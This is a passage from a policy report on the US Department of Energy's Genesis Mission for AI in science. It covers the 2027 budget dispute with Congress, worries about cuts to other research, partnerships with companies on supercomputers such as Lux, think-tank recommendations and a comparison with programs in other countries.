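Hydrogen funds would pay for the new office, so defenders of the request can fairly say that Genesis would take nothing from the Office of Science. But the administration chose to save $1.1 billion on research in the same year that it wanted to spend slightly more than that on computers and related work. It had other ways to make room for that spending, since DOE's total request rose by 11 percent and NNSA's part of it rose by $7.4 billion, more than six times the cut to the Office of Science.

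Genesis also affected how the administration wanted to spend the Office of Science's remaining money. DOE says the cuts to biology reduce "lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". In environmental research, the request would close a facility that measures clouds and radiation in the atmosphere and end most data management, while keeping some modeling work that uses AI. These choices are hard to reconcile with Gil's case for Genesis, which relies heavily on the government's scientific data, because nobody can go back and take atmospheric measurements that were missed. Even the computing division would lose money for mathematics and computer science research, some of which might have improved the methods that Genesis uses.

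The hydrogen money is also a one-time sum, but supercomputers need electricity, staff and repairs every year. Once the transfer ran out, those costs would fall on the annual budget and compete with research grants. Lux is already running without the transfer, so existing accounts or partners' contributions must be covering its costs.

### Congress supports Genesis but rejects the transfer

The House Appropriations Committee passed its 2027 energy bill on May 20, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. The bill would raise the Office of Science's funding to $8.53 billion and provide nothing for the new Office of AI and Quantum, which the committee's report doesn't mention.

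Its members did not reject Genesis itself. A Republican statement in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* presents the bill as supporting the mission. The bill adds $59 million to the computing division, which already leads key parts of Genesis. Villafranca reported that the committee also asked DOE for more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs. The request was reasonable because the administration wanted more than a billion dollars for an office less than six months old.

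The committee was itself willing to reuse infrastructure money. Its bill would move $2.68 billion of unspent funds from the same 2021 law to demonstrations of small nuclear reactors, partly from the clean energy demonstration account that held the hydrogen funds. Genesis was competing for this money with reactor projects that already had named sites and backers in Congress.

The House bill would give Gil's offices about $176 million more than the White House requested, as annual funding rather than a single transfer. The disagreement is more about who decides how to divide the money than about the total. The administration wanted a separate fund for AI and quantum computing, while House appropriators preferred to support Genesis through established programs whose budgets they already oversee.

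The Senate took much longer. E&E News' *Energy-Water, other spending bills on tap* reported in June that partisan disputes had derailed committee votes on its spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft of its energy bill on November 12. Wilkinson reported that the committee, too, rejected the $1.2 billion request, and that it recommended a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. That is about two-fifths of what the administration wanted for the AI and Quantum office alone. Unlike a plain grant of money, a ceiling also limits how much DOE can move into Genesis from other research.

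The House and Senate are further apart on NSF. The White House sought a 55 percent cut for 2027. House appropriators supported a 20 percent cut, while the Senate draft would give the agency a modest increase, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. NSF is one of the agencies expected to contribute to the $5 billion for Genesis. With a budget 20 percent smaller, it would have to take any contribution from grants that were already under pressure.

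Outside the spending bills, Representative Kennedy has proposed a GENESIS Act, and Republicans have written letters supporting the mission. Democrats such as Deborah Ross of North Carolina support its aim but oppose the administration's research cuts. A law endorsing Genesis could protect it better than an executive order, which the next president can revoke. But as with the DOE AI Act, an authorization alone would not provide any money.

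In late November Congress had not passed a final energy spending bill for 2027. A stopgap law was keeping DOE and its laboratories at 2026 funding levels until midnight on December 11. If Congress extends that law unchanged, the Office of Science will avoid the proposed cut, but Genesis will still lack the separate budget that Gil wants. He called Congress an "indispensable partner" in the project, which is meant to last ten years, and it is hard to see how DOE could plan that far ahead on short extensions.

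### What scientists fear

Concern about the rest of science began before the order. On November 20, 2025, DOE announced the offices for fusion and for AI and quantum in a two-paragraph press release. Adrian Cho, a reporter at *Science*, found physicists and former officials worried that the department would build them from pieces of the Office of Science and leave that office with the unfashionable research. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. A former senior manager at the office suspected that the reorganization was partly "performative" and doubted that much would change in practice, but thought the office really had lost standing.

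Robert Rosner, a University of Chicago physicist and former director of Argonne, made the broader objection that the administration's attention to fashionable technologies called into question an understanding dating from the Second World War, that the federal government takes the leading role in maintaining American science. His objection is worth taking seriously because AI itself depended on federal grants for decades, and officials choosing priorities then could easily have passed it over. A program that concentrates on today's most promising method may leave too little money for the work that would produce the next one.

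The 2027 request partly supported these fears, although Congress has so far resisted both the cuts and a separate budget for the AI office. Events at NSF also raised the worry that money Congress approves may not reach researchers. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about "very large discrepancies" between the agency's planned and actual spending for 2026. Kratsios said he didn't know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Kovac does not report that any of the delayed money went to Genesis, but researchers still waiting for grants were likely to suspect that new AI spending would come at their expense.

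The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios answered that too few grants now pursue groundbreaking ideas, and said NSF's awards would remain based on merit. If appointees gained that power, proposals that fit the president's stated priorities, including Genesis, would have a strong advantage over equally good proposals in other fields. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published in November, called for stronger protections in the spending bills and warned that without them the administration could keep delaying and redirecting research funds.

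Few of the organized groups want to stop Genesis. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists and engineers in universities, companies and national laboratories, asked the administration in September to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028. The coalition listed core research as its top priority, but its plan would give the largest increase, $600 million, to a group of national missions that includes Genesis. Foundational research would get an increase of $400 million. The coalition also suggested finding up to $5 billion in unspent or supplemental funds for AI, quantum computing, fusion and laboratory repairs. This is close to the administration's idea for funding Genesis, except that the coalition would leave the research budget intact. The coalition's members would benefit from all this spending, and it does not specify what to cut if Congress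 provides much less.

### The dispute over diverted grants

In 2026 there were reports that DOE was squeezing nuclear physics grants to pay for Genesis. In an interview published on November 20, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

The July awards seem almost certain to have displaced some ordinary grants, because the money came from DOE's existing budget. It is less clear how much this hurt any one field. A nuclear physicist who wins a Genesis award to analyze particle collisions with AI is still doing nuclear physics, even if a colleague who uses a different method loses out. Gil's denial could therefore be accurate about the total for each field even if individual researchers are right that there is less money for their work.

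The $409 million in competitive awards equals only 5 percent of the Office of Science's appropriation for 2026, and DOE may charge part of it to other offices or later years. But much of the science budget pays to build and run large facilities, which managers can't easily cut in the middle of a year, so the money for a sudden new commitment is likely to come out of the smaller share left for grants. A division could keep its full appropriation and still turn down far more proposals than usual.

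DOE could settle the matter by publishing the number and value of new and renewed grants in each field for 2024 through 2026, with Genesis-funded projects listed separately. A drop in ordinary nuclear physics grants, matched by a rise in Genesis awards, would support the critics. If ordinary grants held steady, Gil would have a much stronger case when he asks Congress for more.

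## 2026: overlap with company laboratories, and how other countries do it

Companies have also promised to support Genesis, often with computing, software and staff time instead of cash. The first agreements were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and committed the companies to very little. By December 18, 2025, 24 organizations had signed one with the Department of Energy (DOE), including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) gives no sums and no terms for using data. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for more joint work.

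On February 9, 2026, DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body meant to give partners a single point of contact. It helps members find partners for funding competitions and runs working groups on models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says members contribute computing power, model use, expertise or other in-kind support in return for access to DOE's data, experts and facilities.

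By July the consortium had 41 outside members, and DOE put their commitments at more than $800 million. The Department of Energy (2026) listed computing credits, access to models, expertise and "direct funding" among the contributions, but did not say how much was cash. Two of the pledges are known in more detail. Google promised $40 million in AI tokens (prepaid use of its models) and cloud credits, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Microsoft promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). Neither pledge includes cash, and together they make up about an eighth of the total if DOE counted both.

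Credits are useful to a scientist who would otherwise buy the same service. But each company sets the price of its own credits, and supplying them may cost the company much less than their face value. A laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud may also find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

The new supercomputers involve larger commitments. DOE announced Lux in October 2025, four weeks before the Genesis order, as the first machine under a model in which government and companies both invest and share the computing time. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reported that Oak Ridge would host the equipment and companies would pay for the hardware and software. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) instead describes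 investment by both sides. DOE's figure of more than $1 billion covers both Lux and Discovery, a larger machine that it bought through an ordinary competition and expects in 2028. The public share of Lux's cost is therefore unknown.

The terms for using Lux are clearer. Lux has more than 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, in just over 500 units called nodes. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis, according to OLCF, and the other half are for paying users. AMD will use some of the paid time for development and testing and make some available to new partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or 5 percent of annual capacity. That minimum probably excludes most university groups and small companies.

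Lockwood understands that AMD will pay roughly what its computing time costs Oak Ridge to provide. If so, AMD gains a prominent place to show what its chips can do rather than cheap computing. AMD has invited researchers with funded projects to bring it their models and data problems, so that it can help build "repeatable success stories" for Genesis. DOE expected the shared model to cut supercomputer setup time from years to months, and had promised Lux for early 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that it was live.

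Equinox and Solstice, the two machines planned with NVIDIA and Oracle, are larger. Equinox is planned to have 10,000 GPUs and Solstice 100,000, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Workers were already installing Equinox when NVIDIA published *Powering the Next American Century*, which said Solstice would use NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips. Lockwood found it unclear who would pay for Solstice or where it would be located. That matters to taxpayers because the administration's $1.2 billion request would have supported all three machines, although appropriators in both chambers turned it down.

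### Who owns the results, and is it a subsidy?

The Genesis order requires DOE to create standard agreements on sharing models, owning and licensing inventions, and bringing them to market. This work was still under way in March 2026. According to slides from the DOE Office of Science, one team is responsible for drafting intellectual property language for "lightweight agreements" between companies and laboratories. Gil told members of Congress that access to each model would depend on the data used to train it, MeriTalk reported. That rule deals with security but leaves commercial questions open, such as whether a company that adapts its own model using a laboratory's data may use what it learned in other products, and whether its competitors may get the same data.

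Some critics suspect that Genesis will mainly benefit the companies. VentureBeat's *What enterprises should know about The White House's new AI 'Manhattan Project'* included the heading "So is this just a subsidy for big labs or what?" The article argued that the platform could ease the shortage of capital at private AI laboratories, depending on who gets access and at what price.

The awards so far offer little evidence of a cash subsidy to companies. Companies lead only 19 of the 278 projects that DOE selected in July, and the large AI developers are supposed to be contributing resources. But 157 companies take part in those projects, and Lockwood says that proposals essentially had to include one, with a legally binding letter of commitment. Lockwood could not see what the companies would gain. A reactor developer fairly clearly gains better design tools. An AI developer's gains are harder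 to value, but could include, for example, data from instruments that cost the public billions of dollars and corrections from the scientists who know those data best.

Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain DeLaney urged Gil not to limit partnerships to a select group of companies, and he agreed. DOE could show that it is following through by publishing its partnership agreements and offering the same data on the same terms to any company that passes its security checks.

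### Does DOE repeat what companies already do?

The first argument that Genesis is redundant is that companies far outspend DOE. IFP puts industry's recent investment in new AI data centers at more than $100 billion, and DOE's $1.2 billion request was about 1 percent of that. At that scale, DOE can't lead in general-purpose AI computing.

Companies have also led in building AI models for science, as IFP acknowledges. One of its examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024. Another is the use of AI in biology by drug companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly.

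How far companies can go alone depends on the field. Mathematics needs no particle accelerators, restricted data or physical experiments, and software can check a finished proof. But researchers have to make, heat and break a predicted alloy to find out whether the prediction was right. The companies' lead is a strong reason for DOE not to build its own general reasoning model, and Genesis has already moved toward using commercial ones. It is a much weaker reason for DOE to leave companies the fields where progress depends on an instrument or records that only the government holds.

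Gil's favorite example, AlphaFold, supports public data more than public models, because a company built the model using a public archive. That archive, the Protein Data Bank, began at DOE's Brookhaven National Laboratory. Researchers took 50 years to collect about 200,000 structures, and AlphaFold then predicted 200 million within two years. Gil has said that success for Genesis would mean 50 to 100 comparable breakthroughs in three to five years, according to *Meet Dario Gil*, a profile by the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. That target looks very optimistic, because few fields have an archive as large and consistent as the Protein Data Bank.

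Companies are moving into physical experiments too. IFP names three startups, Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI, that have raised significant capital for autonomous laboratories, a field that DOE's laboratories pioneered in materials science. This weakens the argument that only government will do the laboratory work, at least for materials that investors expect to sell. The argument remains strong for nuclear weapons, old reactor records and accelerators.

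### Is computing the right thing to buy?

At Brookhaven in February 2026, Gil stressed the importance of larger datasets and more computing power (Zhang 2026). But not every field needs more computing. IFP points out that some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI-assisted discovery depends on. In others, AI may produce ideas faster than scientists can test them, which would move the bottleneck from proposing experiments to carrying them out.

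A laboratory that already has a long list of promising materials gains little from a model that makes the list longer. It would do better with another furnace, more time at an X-ray source, or a technician. Autonomous laboratories are well suited to this need for experimental capacity, and Genesis includes them. But in its 2027 budget request, the administration favored AI supercomputers over the DOE division that pays for the X-ray sources.

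Some fields, such as fusion and electric grid planning, test ideas mainly by simulation, so more computing speeds up their testing. Many teams in chemistry and materials science are more likely to be held up by experiments. DOE should therefore ask each Genesis team what is holding it up before deciding what to buy.

### What the think tanks recommend

IFP's analysis from the summer of 2026 is the most detailed outside plan for Genesis. IFP supports the program but considers it too broad, writing that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". The 21 areas in DOE's funding competition only partly matched the 26 challenges. IFP wants DOE to choose a handful and give each a result that voters would understand, such as a specific cut in electricity prices or in the cost of nuclear cleanup. It prefers areas where government has a special role: basic science, classified research and problems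 of national coordination such as the grid.

Cost is a good argument for fewer challenges. IFP notes that some organizations estimate that building AI into a new area of research costs hundreds of millions of dollars. DOE's first $409 million in competitive awards averages less than $20 million for each of the 21 areas, yet DOE has kept adding challenges.

This breadth has a political reason. IFP acknowledges that dropping challenges would favor some national laboratories over others, and that members of Congress might oppose a program that did nothing for their state. It proposes leaving existing grants alone and letting every laboratory compete for the areas that remain. DOE could also narrow the list in early 2027, when the results of its small Phase I awards will provide some evidence about where AI helps.

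IFP also asks DOE to decide whether the challenges or the platform come first, because the two need different organizations. An AI model for nuclear cleanup mostly needs the people and data of Savannah River National Laboratory, plus time on one supercomputer. A general service for materials scientists would have to connect data, computers and robots at many laboratories. Attempting both at once without more money would be "a big lift for the Department".

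For the platform itself, IFP goes through the parts that government might supply:

- **Data.** DOE should keep producing scientific datasets, since it owns large instruments that nobody else has.
- **Models.** It should build a new one only if that adds something to what companies offer, such as openly released weights, training for scientists, or the use of knowledge held in the laboratories.
- **Autonomous laboratories.** It should choose fields that companies have not reached. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's work with the company Ginkgo Bioworks on microbes that live without oxygen may be an example.
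- **Computing.** Because industry spends so much more, DOE may do better to coordinate others and take on early risks than to try to lead alone.

This is sound advice, since companies would find DOE's data much harder to replace than its computing. Lux fits the last recommendation reasonably well because AMD shares the cost. Solstice is harder to judge until DOE explains who is paying for it.

Several of IFP's other proposals concern management. DOE would hire full-time staff who can negotiate with companies, build systems that show each partner only the data it is allowed to see, and keep funding basic research outside the challenges. Congress would ask DOE for measurable goals and a spending plan, and provide more money if the answers were good. IFP warns that a sprawling program that failed would reduce support for AI at DOE for years.

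The Institute for Law & AI, another think tank, was more concerned with control over the platform. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that the order left open who could use it and how DOE would vet them. They were especially worried about biology, where AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. Federal rules clearly cover federally funded research, but it is less clear which rules cover a private scientist who uses a federal model in independent experiments. Releasing models openly, which Public Knowledge and IFP both see as a benefit of a public program, makes that problem harder in biology than in most other fields.

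The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called Genesis a "high-conviction bet" that AI can speed up research, and also a bet on the government's ability to coordinate. It noted that other administration actions had sent mixed signals about science, and questioned how officials would choose future challenges when several agencies already keep their own lists of critical technologies. None of the three think tanks opposes the program. Harsher criticism has come from individuals such as Lockwood, who regards much of Genesis as relabeled existing money.

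### Other countries' programs

Other governments have divided the work between public bodies and companies in different ways. The figures below for Britain, the European Union, China and Japan are from plans announced by the end of 2025, so later budgets may differ.

| | Operator | Money | Researchers' access | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States:** Genesis Mission | DOE and its laboratories | More than $5 billion in agency pledges, mostly redirected | Competitive awards and accounts on the platform | Share the cost of computers; supply models and credits |
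| **United Kingdom:** AI for Science Strategy | The science ministry and the national research funder | Up to £137 million, with public computers funded separately | Researchers apply for time on national AI computers | Supply machines; Google DeepMind agreed to open an automated laboratory |
| **European Union:** RAISE, a shared resource for AI in science | European Commission | €107 million for a pilot, and €600 million planned for access to computing | Grant competitions and time on shared European computers | Join research projects and supply machines |
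| **China:** AI for Science and the "AI Plus" plan | Science ministry, national science foundation and other bodies | No single published total | State grants and national computing centers | Join state projects and build their own scientific models |
| **Japan:** scientific AI models and the FugakuNEXT supercomputer | RIKEN, a national research institute | About ¥110 billion for FugakuNEXT | Researchers apply for time on the current machine, Fugaku | Fujitsu and NVIDIA help design FugakuNEXT |

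The sums are not comparable because Japan's is for one supercomputer, Britain's is for a strategy that relies on machines with a separate budget, and the American total includes research that agencies might have funded anyway. Access is easier to compare. Britain grants access to its national AI computers much as NAIRR does, whereas most Genesis awards are for problems the government has chosen.

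Japan is also the first international partner in Genesis. In June 2026 DOE and Japan's science and economy ministries announced a $1 billion research effort. The first project is on laboratory systems that combine AI with robots, and joint teams will also work on quantum information, materials, fusion, biotechnology and particle physics. The Potomac Officers Club does not report how the two countries will split the cost. Gil had said in April that he wanted to extend Genesis to a "limited number of trusted partners".

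Few of these programs have reported scientific results, so comparing them can show what governments have found workable, but not which approach produces more science for the money. The comparison does weaken one argument on each side of the American debate. Several countries with far smaller technology industries than America's still pay for public AI computing, so their governments evidently don't expect companies to meet every scientific need. But most of these countries depend on the same few chipmakers, which suggests that a national program doesn't make a country's science independent of those chipmakers.
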